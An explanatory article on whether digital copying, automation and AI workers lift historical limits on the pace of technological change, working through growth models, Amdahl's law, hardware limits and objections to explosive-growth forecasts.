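# Do digital copying and automation remove historical limits on the pace of technological change?

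## The limits in question and how a change of pace is measured

The pace of technological change is the speed at which people find new methods, turn them into products and put them to use. For most of history, three human limits held that pace down: people passed on knowledge one person at a time, goods took human labour to make, and workers had to rest for much of the day. Computers now copy a text or a program in moments, automated machines work without an operator, and both can run day and night. Opinions differ widely on how this affects the pace of change. The futurologist Ray Kurzweil has long argued that change is speeding up and that the acceleration is itself growing. The economist Robert Gordon suggests that the past 250 years of growth may prove an aberration in human history. The Open University's *Technology, innovation and management* sets out both positions. The disagreement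 is partly about evidence and partly about which quantity to measure.

### Teaching, hands and hours

In 1442 the Nuremberg scribe Heinrich Kun copied a German Bible in two volumes, of 375 and 324 leaves. He finished the first in Lent and the second on 27 August, according to his notes in the Bodleian Library's *Massive manuscripts and weary scribe*. If he went straight on from one to the other, he copied roughly two leaves of the second volume a day. His pace was ordinary. A Bible could easily take a year, according to Smarthistory's *Words, words, words*, because a quill made only downward strokes and the scribe had to build each letter from several of them. The British Library's *The burden of writing* also describes a long apprenticeship before a pupil could hope to become a master.

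Digital copying removes nearly all of Kun's labour but does less to replace the apprenticeship. Part of what a master teaches is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that its holder cannot fully write down and that others learn by practice or from another person. Copying a manual does not transfer that skill. Software that does skilled work raises the question again, because copying a program also copies whatever skill it has.

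In *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics illustrates with an invented example how production depends on workers. Alice employs ten people who dig a mile of trench a day by hand, and she would need ten more to dig two miles. Bob digs the same mile with two employees and an excavator, so each of his workers produces five times as much, but a second excavator would be of little use to him without a second crew. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) makes the same point about a whole economy. If an economy adds machines but not workers, eventually no worker is free to operate another machine. Automation in the strict sense replaces the crew too, so output can grow with the number of machines.

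Bob's excavator also stops when his crew goes home, so in a normal workweek it runs for 40 of 168 hours. Running it continuously would multiply its working time by 4.2 at most, and by less in practice, because machines need repair. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook lists rising downtime as one way equipment loses capacity as it ages. Bob could hire a night crew, but then the excavator's hours would be limited by the number of workers he could hire instead of the length of their workweek.

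### Invention, innovation and diffusion

One stage of technological change can speed up without the next doing so. Fagerberg (2003), in *Innovation*, defines invention as the first occurrence of an idea for a new product or process, and innovation as its first commercialisation. Diffusion is the spread of the result among users. A book review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, illustrates all three stages with one example, based on a scheme by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Building a new large language model (a program that learns from text and produces text) is invention, using it to make a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

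The gaps between these stages can be long. Fagerberg notes that it is not uncommon for several decades to pass between invention and innovation, because a firm needs production skills, market knowledge, distribution and finance as well as an idea. Sometimes a complementary invention is missing. Leonardo da Vinci reportedly had quite advanced ideas for an airplane, but he lacked the materials, the production skills and above all a suitable power source, which came only with the internal combustion engine.

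Concorde stalled at a later stage, when it failed to spread. It flew at up to 2,140 km/h and carried paying passengers from 1976 to 2003, but its makers built only 20, each with room for about a hundred people. One of Gordon's examples is the speed of mass travel, which rose from about 5 km/h in the horse-drawn omnibus of 1860 to about 800 km/h in the Boeing 707 of 1958 and has not risen since. The peak would be Concorde instead of the 707 if the measure were inventions rather than what most passengers use. Kurzweil's favourite series, the processing speed of computers, measures neither inventions nor what most people use.

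The order of the stages is a simplification. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, economists began to describe technology as a sequence from invention to diffusion, and Godin (2013), in *Invention Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation*, complains that this sequence has received little critical attention. Fagerberg cites Stephen Kline and Nathan Rosenberg, who argued that most important innovations change drastically after their introduction, and that the later improvements may matter more economically than the first version. Slow adoption can therefore slow improvement too.

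### What people can copy and what they must build

The economist Paul Romer (1990) calls an input rival when one person's use of it keeps everyone else from using it. An hour of a particular surgeon's time is rival in this sense. Designs and instructions are non-rival, which makes copying them valuable, because any number of people can use them at once without using them up. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a recipe of water, salts and sugar that saves children with diarrhoea and does not become scarcer as more parents use it.

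Jones explains why the difference matters for growth. Suppose output is Y = F(A, X), where A is the stock of ideas and X is everything rival, including buildings, workers and materials. A firm can double its output by building an identical second factory, without inventing the product again, so F(A, 2X) = 2Y. If the stock of ideas also doubles, output more than doubles: F(2A, 2X) > 2Y. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and much of the theoretical case for faster growth starts from it.

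Kun's Bible was already non-rival in this sense, since copying the text did not use it up, but each copy took parchment and a year of a scribe's work. Romer observes that if one treats the physical medium as the good, a non-rival input has a high cost for the first unit and none for later ones. That describes a file almost exactly, though it was a poor description of a manuscript. Patents and other laws can still keep people from using an idea, and societies can forget one, as happened with Roman concrete.

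Running a program differs from copying it because the computer that runs it is rival. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), copies of the best AI system share a fixed stock of computing hardware, which caps the work they can do. In the longer run, though, hardware is an accumulable input, meaning that its quantity grows when people invest more output in it. Land is not accumulable. By Davidson's account, human labour has not behaved like an accumulable input since about 1880, because growing richer no longer led families to have more children. The central question of the growth models is whether machines that substitute for workers would make labour accumulable again.

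To detect a change of pace in economic data, statisticians mostly use total factor productivity (TFP), the growth in output that more labour and more capital do not explain. In a Bureau of Labor Statistics example, Alice and Bob each dig a mile of trench a day. Bob has an excavator and eight fewer workers than Alice, but the excavator costs as much as those workers would, so their TFP is the same. Carlos has two employees and an excavator, just as Bob has, but digs a mile and a half a day, so his TFP is 50% higher.

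For an economy the calculation is a subtraction:

growth of TFP = growth of output − (capital's share × growth of capital) − (labour's share × growth of labour)

Suppose that output grows by 3% a year, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, and that capital receives 30% of income and labour 70%. Then TFP grows by 3 − 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.4% a year. This remainder is an imperfect measure of technology because it excludes inventions that nobody uses yet and, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics handbook, includes the effects of better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms.

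### A higher level or faster growth

Output per head in the technologically leading countries has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, according to Davidson. At a constant annual growth rate g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is 35 years at 2% and about 2.6 years at 30%. A one-time doubling of output does not change the later growth rate. Each path in the table starts from an output of 100 before any change.

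| Path | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 100 | 122 | 200 |
| One doubling at once, then 2% a year | 200 | 244 | 400 |
| 30% a year | 100 | 1,379 | about 973,000 |

The one-time doubling is a level effect, whereas a lasting rise in the rate is a growth effect. In the standard example of a level effect, from Mankiw's economics textbook, a country that saves more grows rapidly for a time and then slows as it reaches a new steady state. Page explains in *Tax Reform Affects The Level Of Economic Output* that a larger stock of machines wears out in larger amounts, until replacement absorbs the extra investment. Whether a change has a level effect or a growth effect can depend on the theory used. The OBR, the British fiscal watchdog, notes in *The fiscal mix and output* that investment and education can raise growth permanently in endogenous growth theory, which explains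 technical progress from within the model, but raise it only temporarily in neoclassical theory.

A level effect is easy to mistake for a growth effect while it is under way. If the doubling takes ten years, growth in that decade runs at about 9.3% a year, and a statistician in year five cannot tell from the output figures alone that it will drop back to 2%.

The same caution applies to "explosive growth", which usually means growth of world output at about 30% a year or more. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, reports that world output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, so explosive growth would be roughly ten times as fast. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use a stricter definition, under which world output in a year must exceed 130% of its maximum in all previous years. This rules out a rebound from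 a disaster but not a level effect. A one-time doubling of output spread evenly over two years would qualify, because output would grow by about 41% in each year. Erdil and Besiroglu also count a brief surge from rapid automation among the routes to explosive growth.

### Speeding up part of a process

Most of the changes at issue make some steps of a process faster and leave others as they were. Computer scientists worked out the arithmetic for this in the 1960s, when they wanted to know how much a program would gain from many processors at once. Take a job that lasts one unit of time. A share p of that time goes to steps that become s times faster, so those steps now take p/s. The remaining steps still take 1 − p. The total speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

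total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, and Hill and Marty's *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* gives it in this general form. If four fifths of a job (p = 0.8) becomes a hundred times faster (s = 100), the new time is 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208 of the original, so the whole job goes about 4.8 times faster. If that four fifths took no time at all, the job would go 5 times faster, which is the limit given by 1/(1 − p).

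| Share of time accelerated (p) | Total speed-up at s = 10 | Total speed-up at s = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

At p = 0.8, making the fast steps another ten times faster adds very little to the total speed-up, while extending the acceleration to 95% of the work more than triples it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates these two kinds of progress for AI research, with one variable for how much an AI system produces per unit of hardware and another for the share of research tasks it can do. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasters were asked how likely it was that as much AI progress as occurred in the six years from 2018 to 2024 would happen in two years. That would be a threefold speed-up, which the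 formula shows is possible for a fixed sequence of steps only if at least two thirds of the time lies in steps that get faster.

Amdahl's estimates show how heavily the possible gain depends on p. In 1967 he put the part of real programs that had to run in sequence at about 40% of instructions, and thought that programmers might halve it but were very unlikely to cut it to a third. He concluded that parallel computing would never speed programs up by more than five to seven times, as HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) recounts. John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people with more processors take on larger problems, in which the sequential part may be a smaller share of the work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies both arguments to AI agents: the parts of a task that need new human judgement limit the gain on a fixed project, but people can use the agents to get through more routine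 work in the same time. Amdahl's law also assumes that the steps follow one another and that none can replace another. Growth economists relax the second assumption with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

A speed-up alone also does not determine whether output rises once to a higher level or keeps growing at a faster rate. Making a factory work 4.8 times faster causes a one-time rise in its output. If research speeds up by the same factor, it yields ideas at a higher rate, but output growth stays higher only if later ideas do not become correspondingly harder to find.

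### Removed, relaxed or replaced

For each of the three historical limits the evidence has to decide between three answers.

- **The limit is removed.** The old constraint stops mattering and nothing else holds the process near its former pace. In Amdahl's terms p is close to 1, and the total speed-up keeps rising as the machines improve.
- **The limit is relaxed.** The same step still sets the pace, at a better rate. A machine that goes from 40 hours a week to 168 gains a factor of 4.2, after which the week has no more hours to give.
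- **The limit is replaced by the next slowest step.** In the case of p = 0.8 and s = 100, the untouched fifth of the work ends up taking 96% of the remaining time. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, thinks that science is in this position, with data agreements, the training of scientists and peer review as the steps that AI barely touches.

A measured speed-up of 4.8 times could come from a process in which every step runs 4.8 times faster and may get faster still. It could also come from one in which four fifths of the work has become almost instantaneous, so that speeding up that part further would make almost no difference. To distinguish the two, researchers have to time the individual steps before and after the change, and check whether invention, innovation and diffusion have all sped up.

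## Growth models in which workers can be copied

The strongest theoretical case for much faster technological change starts from a similarity between past farming economies and a possible economy of artificial workers. In both, higher output can support a larger workforce, which finds more ideas. Higher output stopped leading to a larger workforce around 1880, but machines that can do people's work would restore that link.

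### When more output meant more people

The economist Michael Kremer modeled the historical half of this argument in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In his model, income per head stays near subsistence because when farmers produce more food, more of their children survive. Population therefore rises in proportion to output. If each person has the same small chance of finding a useful idea, a larger population finds ideas faster. Everyone can use the same idea at once, so each idea raises the output of the whole population. More output feeds more people, who find ideas faster still, so growth accelerates.

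In the rough estimates of world output that Davidson uses, annual growth first exceeded 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took some 6,400 years and the second about 500. Kremer also found a natural test of population's effect on technology. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from one another. Their ranking by population at the time matches their ranking by technology in 1500, a match that chance alone would produce once in 120 times. Population need not be the whole explanation, though. Davidson points out that Eurasia seems to have started with more plants and animals that people could domesticate.

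Once families stopped having more children as they got richer, extra output raised incomes instead. The number of researchers kept growing, mainly because a rising share of workers went into research. By one estimate that Davidson cites, that rising share accounts for 58% of growth since 1950. The share cannot rise forever, and the United Nations expects population growth to slow. The theory that gives reason to expect explosive growth from artificial workers therefore also implies that growth will probably fade without them if nothing else changes. In one projection in Davidson's survey, income per head grows by an average of only 0.45% a year until 2100.

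The economist Robin Hanson describes past growth as a series of steps rather than a smooth acceleration, with output taking more than 200,000 years to double among foragers, about 900 years among farmers, and about 15 years in the industrial economy. Each step made growth between 60 and 250 times faster. Another step of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson suggests that a technology for copying human minds into computers could cause the next step, and in *The Age of Em* (2016) he worked out what such an economy might look like.

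Two past steps are very weak evidence for a third. But the economic historians who emphasise a break at the industrial revolution have some support, even from a model of smooth acceleration. David Roodman fitted such a model to 12,000 years of data, and growth around the industrial revolution was faster than the model predicted. Growth since 1960 has been slower than it predicted, as one would expect if the loop had broken. Davidson concludes that the loop probably played an important part in history, alongside structural changes that it does not explain.

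### Copying a worker along with the skills

*The Duplicator* (2021), by Holden Karnofsky, illustrates the forward-looking half of the argument with an imaginary machine that instantly copies any person. A copied surgeon is already trained, whereas an extra worker in Kremer's farming economy took some fifteen or twenty years to raise and teach. The duplicator therefore removes this delay as well as the limit on the number of workers. Karnofsky argues that such a machine would make the world economy grow explosively, and that software able to do what people do would have much the same effect.

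Erdil and Besiroglu add two advantages of AI systems that human workers lack. A company can train a system once and spread the cost over every copy it runs. It can also test many systems and copy only the best, whereas an employer has to hire from people of widely varying ability.

However, copying workers does not increase the supply of fixed inputs they need, such as land for farmhands or operating theatres for surgeons. Growth accelerates only if the extra workers find ideas fast enough to make up for this crowding, and a short calculation shows when they do.

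### The acceleration condition

Suppose that machines have taken over all the work. Output Y then depends on the stock of ideas A, the stock of machines K and a fixed input F, such as land, that nobody can make more of:

Y = A · K^(1−r) · F^r

The exponent r measures how much the fixed input matters. If r is 0.1, doubling the machines on the same land multiplies output by 2^0.9, or about 1.87. People invest a constant share s of output in new machines, so the stock of machines grows at the rate sY/K, leaving wear aside. Machines also do the research:

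dA/dt = c · K^m · A^f

Here c is a constant. The exponent m measures how much additional researchers speed up discovery. It is 1 if twice as many researchers find ideas twice as fast, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent f measures how past ideas affect the search for new ones. If f is 1, a constant research effort raises technology by the same percentage each year. If f is 0, it adds the same absolute amount each year, and if f is negative, it adds less each year.

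Write gK for the growth rate of machines and gA for the growth rate of ideas. Then

gK = s · A · F^r / K^r

gA = c · K^m / A^(1−f)

The growth of machines speeds up if A rises faster than K^r, which means that gA/gK is greater than r. The growth of ideas speeds up if K^m rises faster than A^(1−f), which means that gA/gK is less than m/(1−f). Both speed up when gA/gK lies between these two values, and for f below 1 such a range exists only if

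m / (1 − f) > r

Whatever its starting value, gA/gK settles at (m + r)/(2 − f), which always lies between r and m/(1−f). So growth keeps accelerating if m/(1−f) is greater than r, is steady if the two are equal, and slows down if r is greater. Using 1% more machines on the same land lowers output per machine by r%, and 1% more research eventually raises the level of technology by m/(1−f)%, so growth accelerates when the gain from research is larger than the loss from crowding more machines onto the land.

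*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence on f, and concludes that ideas are getting harder to find. Doubling the density of a chip, for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, the paper's data imply an f of about −2 if m is 1. The research needed to keep technology growing at the same percentage rate is then proportional to A^(1−f), or A³, so it rises eightfold each time technology doubles.

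Even with returns this steep, growth accelerates as long as the fixed input's exponent is below a third, because m = 1 and f = −2 make the left side of the inequality 1/3. Kremer's high-end estimate of land's share of output, taken from share-cropping contracts, was a third, so a farming economy with such steep returns would have been at the threshold. Davidson uses an exponent of 0.1 for a modern economy. Erdil and Besiroglu derive an equivalent condition and put the left side at 0.32 on the same US data. They also cite meta-analyses with m = 0.2 and f = 0.8, which make the left side 1.

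Growth can therefore accelerate even as ideas become harder to find, provided that the number of researchers can grow with output. This condition also suggests why acceleration ended. Davidson checks whether more steeply diminishing returns to research could have ended it without any change in family size. He finds that, for any f from 0.5 down to −2, growth in these models accelerates if labour can grow with output and settles at a steady rate if labour grows independently of output.

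Taken literally, the equations imply that output becomes infinite in a finite time, which economists do not believe. Davidson replies that every growth model fails outside some range, and that one can use this model to describe growth before that point without believing that output will become infinite.

A more practical weakness is that the condition determines the direction of change but not its speed. With m = 1, f = −2 and r = 0.1, the equations imply that output growth would take about 200 years to rise from 3% a year to 30%, and about 45 years to rise from 10% to 30%. An economy could satisfy the condition by a wide margin and still stay far from explosive growth for several generations, unless artificial workers also made growth jump at the outset. Whether they would depends mainly on their price.

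The calculation also assumes that machines do everything. If people still do part of the work, growth depends on capital's share of production and research. With that share at about 40% in both, Davidson finds no acceleration. In his version of the model, the share would have to exceed 75% before growth took off, and it has risen by about 5% in 20 years. Jones and Tonetti study how far a few remaining human tasks can hold back the rest in their work on weak links.

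### What an artificial worker would cost

Erdil and Besiroglu have a second argument that needs no new ideas at all. They hold technology constant, let labour account for 70% of production, and assume that anyone can buy an artificial worker as productive as an average American at a price p. With a saving rate s, output then grows by 30% a year or more if

p ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

The estimate of p uses Joseph Carlsmith's figure of about 10^15 operations a second for the computation in a human brain. At the prices of the time, hardware and electricity for that much computation cost about $15,000 per worker. The economy would then have to save about 20% of its output, which is common in Western countries and low by East Asian standards.

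The result depends heavily on the price of a worker. If each worker costs $150,000, as a higher estimate of the brain's computation implies, the formula gives growth of only about 6% a year at the same saving rate. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the price of a given amount of computation has been halving about every two and a half years, so an expensive worker would become cheap within about a decade. However, their calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies. They put the price of an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding at around $100,000, and adding one per worker would bring the formula's growth rate down to about 7%. They also ignore the effect of so much new demand on chip prices.

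There is also a conceptual problem with assuming that twice as many workers would make twice as many of the same goods. This is easy to picture if the number of consumers doubles too, but if the population stays the same, the extra output has to consist of things that the same people still want. Erdil and Besiroglu partly accept this objection, but answer that most people live far below the standard of the richest in their own country, so output could rise a great deal without new products.

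Hanson reached a similar result in 2001 with a model in which computers first do only the jobs that suit them best and eventually do most jobs. In Davidson's account, full automation raises growth in that model from 4.3% a year to 45%, because the productivity of computers doubles every two years. Erdil and Besiroglu also describe a case in which growth is explosive only for a while. If machines could supply unlimited amounts of nine tenths of all tasks, and people moved to the remaining tenth, output could rise a hundredfold even though the tasks complement one another fairly strongly. Growth would be explosive if this happened within a decade, but it would be a one-time increase in the level of output. The size of the increase depends heavily on the supply being unlimited. If AI supplied only nine times the present input to each task, output could rise no more than tenfold even with full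 automation.

All these models take the saving rate as given, but automation may change it. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026), part of the investment in automation comes out of wages, so a rapid loss of wages can leave automation without funding. Automation sustains itself only when the owners of machines and artificial labour save enough from their own income to cover further investment. Automation can bring the economy closer to that point even while it lowers output slightly, because it moves income from workers to those owners.

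### Free copies, costly hardware

Copying a trained AI system costs almost nothing, but every working copy occupies hardware. How many copies a given stock of hardware can run follows from two rules of thumb for language models, which read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Using the trained model takes about 2N operations per token. In the time that a training run took, the same hardware can therefore process

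6ND / 2N = 3D tokens

The size of the model cancels out because a larger model takes more computation to run but was trained on proportionally more hardware. Suppose D is 15 trillion and training took 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The hardware can then process 45 trillion tokens in 100 days, or about 5.2 million a second. If each worker processes 10 tokens a second, the hardware can run about 520,000 workers as soon as training ends. Working all 168 hours of the week, they would put in as many hours as about 2.2 million people on a 40-hour week.

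These figures are illustrative, and most of the corrections lower them. Chips process many tokens at once during training, but a model writes its own text one token at a time, and the chips are idle for much of that time while data arrives from memory. If they did a quarter as much useful work per second as in training, they could run 130,000 workers instead of 520,000. Processing long documents also takes more than 2N operations per token. The figure of 10 tokens a second is an assumed speed and doesn't account for how many tokens a piece of work takes. If a system wrote a hundred tokens of trial and error for every one it kept, the original 520,000 would fall to 5,200. The same hardware also cannot run workers and train their successor at the same time.

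Erdil and Besiroglu also find a limit, in their case from the supply of computing hardware. Using Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, they calculate that all the hardware in the world at the time of their paper could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than their figure of 165 million for the American labour force. Skills could have been copied at once, but running more workers would have required factories to make more chips.

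Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, build a growth theory around this difference. They divide inputs by what they do instead of by whether they are human. Hardware is everything that performs physical action, including muscles, machines and computers. Software is everything that supplies instructions, including human thought and programs. Production needs both, so abundant software cannot make up for missing hardware. In the simplest version, output is

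Y = F(L + K, H + P)

where L is manual labour, K is machines, H is human cognitive work and P is programs. Because a program costs almost nothing to copy, P grows until it fills all the computers available. (F stands here for the way in which the economy combines inputs, and no longer for land.)

If programs come to do all the thinking, software grows with the number of computers and the stock of ideas until it outruns hardware, which becomes the scarce input. Output is then roughly proportional to hardware, and its growth depends on how much people invest in more hardware. Growiec and colleagues expect growth about ten times as fast as today's, but in their main scenario it does not accelerate indefinitely. Their model differs from the acceleration condition, Y = A · K^(1−r) · F^r, in which better ideas can raise the output of every machine without limit. They let ideas improve only the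 instructions, arguing that thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy that a physical action needs.

Their American data for 1968 to 2019 support the description of the past better than the forecast. Software grew by 3.5% a year and hardware by 1.8%, and programs contributed 0.75 percentage points to annual output growth of 2.7%. But the forecast requires programs to replace people, and over that period the two complemented each other, with an elasticity of substitution of only 0.36. The division of equipment into hardware and software is also rough, because the share of each kind that counts as software was inferred from the occupations that use it.

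### Copies that do research

Artificial workers could change the pace of invention even if they were common only in research. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and that the cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of people. AI's growth hardly affects total cognitive labour while its share is small, but once that share rivals the human share, the total grows almost as fast as AI's contribution. They conclude that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

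In the research equation above, with m = 1 and f = −2, technology that grows by 1% a year needs research effort that grows by 3% a year, or about twentyfold in a century. Making the same progress in a decade would require ten times as much effort at each level of technology. Effort would have to jump tenfold at the start and then grow twentyfold over the decade, reaching about 200 times today's level. If the supply of AI researchers grew tenfold every year after matching the human total, it would pass that level in less than two and a half years.

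The argument's weak point is its assumption that research consists of thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect large gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, but smaller ones in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. If so, a century of progress in a decade would be an average across fields that advanced at very different speeds.

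The loop could close first in AI research, because its results improve the AI systems doing the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* examines whether progress there could accelerate without more hardware or people. Since K is fixed in this case, all the extra labour has to come from software that is more efficient (more work per unit of hardware) and more capable (able to do a larger share of tasks). If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, while improving capability alone spreads the same hardware over more tasks without adding labour.

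Efficiency and capability therefore both have to improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of AI research. For efficiency, each doubling of cumulative research effort has to more than double the work that the hardware can do. For capability, each doubling has to more than double the amount of research that would be possible if hardware were unlimited and people did only the tasks that AI cannot do.

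Estimates based on recent AI progress are 3.45 doublings for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency estimate is barely above 1, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. In the paper's simulations, which draw the uncertain inputs at random, progress accelerates by itself in 49% of draws. That share is 0% in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

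The 49% applies to a narrow case that excludes additional chips, which would help acceleration, and the hardware AI companies need to train new models and run experiments, where a shortage would hurt it. The estimate does show that the growing difficulty of finding ideas matters more when hardware is fixed. If output can buy more machines, f = −2 still leaves ample room for acceleration, but with a fixed stock of chips the odds are close to even.

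### Objections and replies

*Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, disputes the claim that self-improving AI systems would quickly become many times more intelligent than people. Thorstad thinks the claim's defenders have not supported the growth rates they assume. He first argues that sustained acceleration is rare, so anyone who predicts it needs strong evidence. Davidson replies to arguments of this kind that growth of 0.3% in 1400 and 3% in 1900 also lay outside all previous experience. This shows that a break with the past is possible, but two breaks in several thousand years do not make another likely in any given century.

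Thorstad also relies on the finding that ideas become harder to find. The growth models already include this, as the case of f = −2 shows, so the objection has most force where hardware cannot grow. His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If a single necessary step is hard to improve, it limits the gains from progress elsewhere. Davidson puts the chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth at less than half, but admits that he spent very little time on the question. Thorstad adds that hardware and energy are limited, and that exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear gains in tasks such as chess. Even if that pattern holds for intelligence, growth models in which workers multiply do not require each worker to become cleverer, though they do require workers good enough to replace people.

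Erdil and Besiroglu judge how likely each of nine counterarguments is to prevent explosive growth if AI can do most or all human work. On their scale, "unlikely" means a probability of 10% to 33%, and "very unlikely" means 1% to 10%.

| Counterargument | Chance that it prevents explosive growth | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation will restrict AI | Unlikely | The gains give countries strong reasons to evade or repeal restrictions |
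| Land, energy or other inputs cannot grow fast enough | Unlikely | There is room for output to grow about a hundredfold first |
| Automation will spread slowly | Unlikely | Even a slow transition should take 30 to 40 years, and the last tasks bring the largest gains |
| AI will be too unreliable or hard to control | Unlikely | A large share of tasks would have to stay with people |
| Research will prove harder than expected | Very unlikely | Cheap artificial workers raise output without new ideas |
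| Official statistics will miss the growth | Unlikely | Output figures in rich countries show little systematic error |
| People will prefer goods and services from people | Very unlikely | Output could still rise about eightfold if a quarter of tasks stayed human |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Very unlikely | None of them made labour accumulable |
| Physics sets limits | Very unlikely | The economy is still far below them |

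Some of these replies support one another less than they appear to. The reply about research relies on artificial workers being cheap, and their price depends on an uncertain estimate of the brain. The reply about slow automation could fail if growth takes too long. Output that rose ten-thousandfold over 80 years would grow by about 12% a year, which would be extraordinary but not explosive.

The combined risk from the nine obstacles can also be large even if each risk is small. If the nine were independent, the chance that none of them prevented explosive growth would be between 9% and 57%, depending on where each risk falls in its range. Erdil and Besiroglu give a somewhat higher estimate of "about as likely as not", which on their scale means 33% to 66%. They argue that this is justified because the risks are correlated, since if AI overcomes one obstacle, it will probably overcome others.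 They also think that a probability below 20% would be unreasonable.

Davidson is more cautious. He puts the chance of explosive growth this century above 10%, because he thinks sufficiently advanced AI has a more than 30% chance of arriving in time and, if it does, a more than one-in-three chance of causing such growth. Most economists would probably go lower. In the most comprehensive expert survey he could find, every respondent thought it at least 90% likely that income per head would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the organisers had shown them growth figures only for the twentieth century and had not asked about advanced AI.

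Several of the nine counterarguments depend on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Regulation, unreliable AI and a preference for human service would all leave some work to people, and the lower the elasticity, the more that remaining work limits total output. Erdil and Besiroglu take their values from studies of capital and labour in the American economy, which put the elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. They concede that explosive growth might well not happen if the elasticity were one third and a quarter of all tasks were left to people.

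## Growth models in which some tasks stay slow

Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Electric light, combustion engines, antibiotics, transistors and the internet all arrived in that time without visibly changing the rate. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive.

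One explanation is that the economy needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, raises this possibility. This explanation fits the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. Jones emphasises another explanation, that each invention sped up some tasks but not others. The slow tasks, which he calls weak links, held back overall growth. In models built on this idea, machines can improve without limit, but the pace of growth depends on how much of the work they can take over.

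### How unlimited output can add very little

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because its rubber seals had turned brittle in the cold, and better engines would not have saved it. The accident partly inspired Kremer's "O-ring" theory of economic development, as Conversable Economist recounts. In most production, strength in one input can make up for weakness in another more easily than in a shuttle launch, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily.

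Suppose cooks' pay rises 10% relative to waiters', and a restaurant responds by employing about 3% fewer cooks per waiter. The elasticity between cooks and waiters is then about 0.3, the percentage change in the mix divided by the percentage change in relative pay. The elasticity is zero for left and right shoes, because people buy them in equal numbers whatever their prices, and very high for two brands of bottled water.

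A standard formula shows what σ implies for total output. If a is the amount of cooking, b is the amount of serving and the two have equal weight, the restaurant's output is

Y = (½ · a^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · b^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The table holds serving at 1 and increases only the cooking.

| Cooking | Output at σ = 0.3 | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
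| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 1.98 | 10.0 | 30.3 |
| Unlimited | 1.35 | 2.00 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

When σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the cooking term shrinks towards zero as the amount of cooking becomes very large. Output then depends on serving alone, so the amount of serving limits how much the restaurant can produce. There is no such limit when σ is one or more, although at σ = 1 the restaurant still needs some of both.

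The elasticity σ also determines how spending shifts when an input becomes cheaper. If σ is below one, the input's share of total spending falls, because people do not buy enough extra to make up for the lower price. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this test to computers. The share of private business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though a chip now has some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The fall suggests an elasticity below one, but this calls for caution because computers were also getting cheaper when the share rose.

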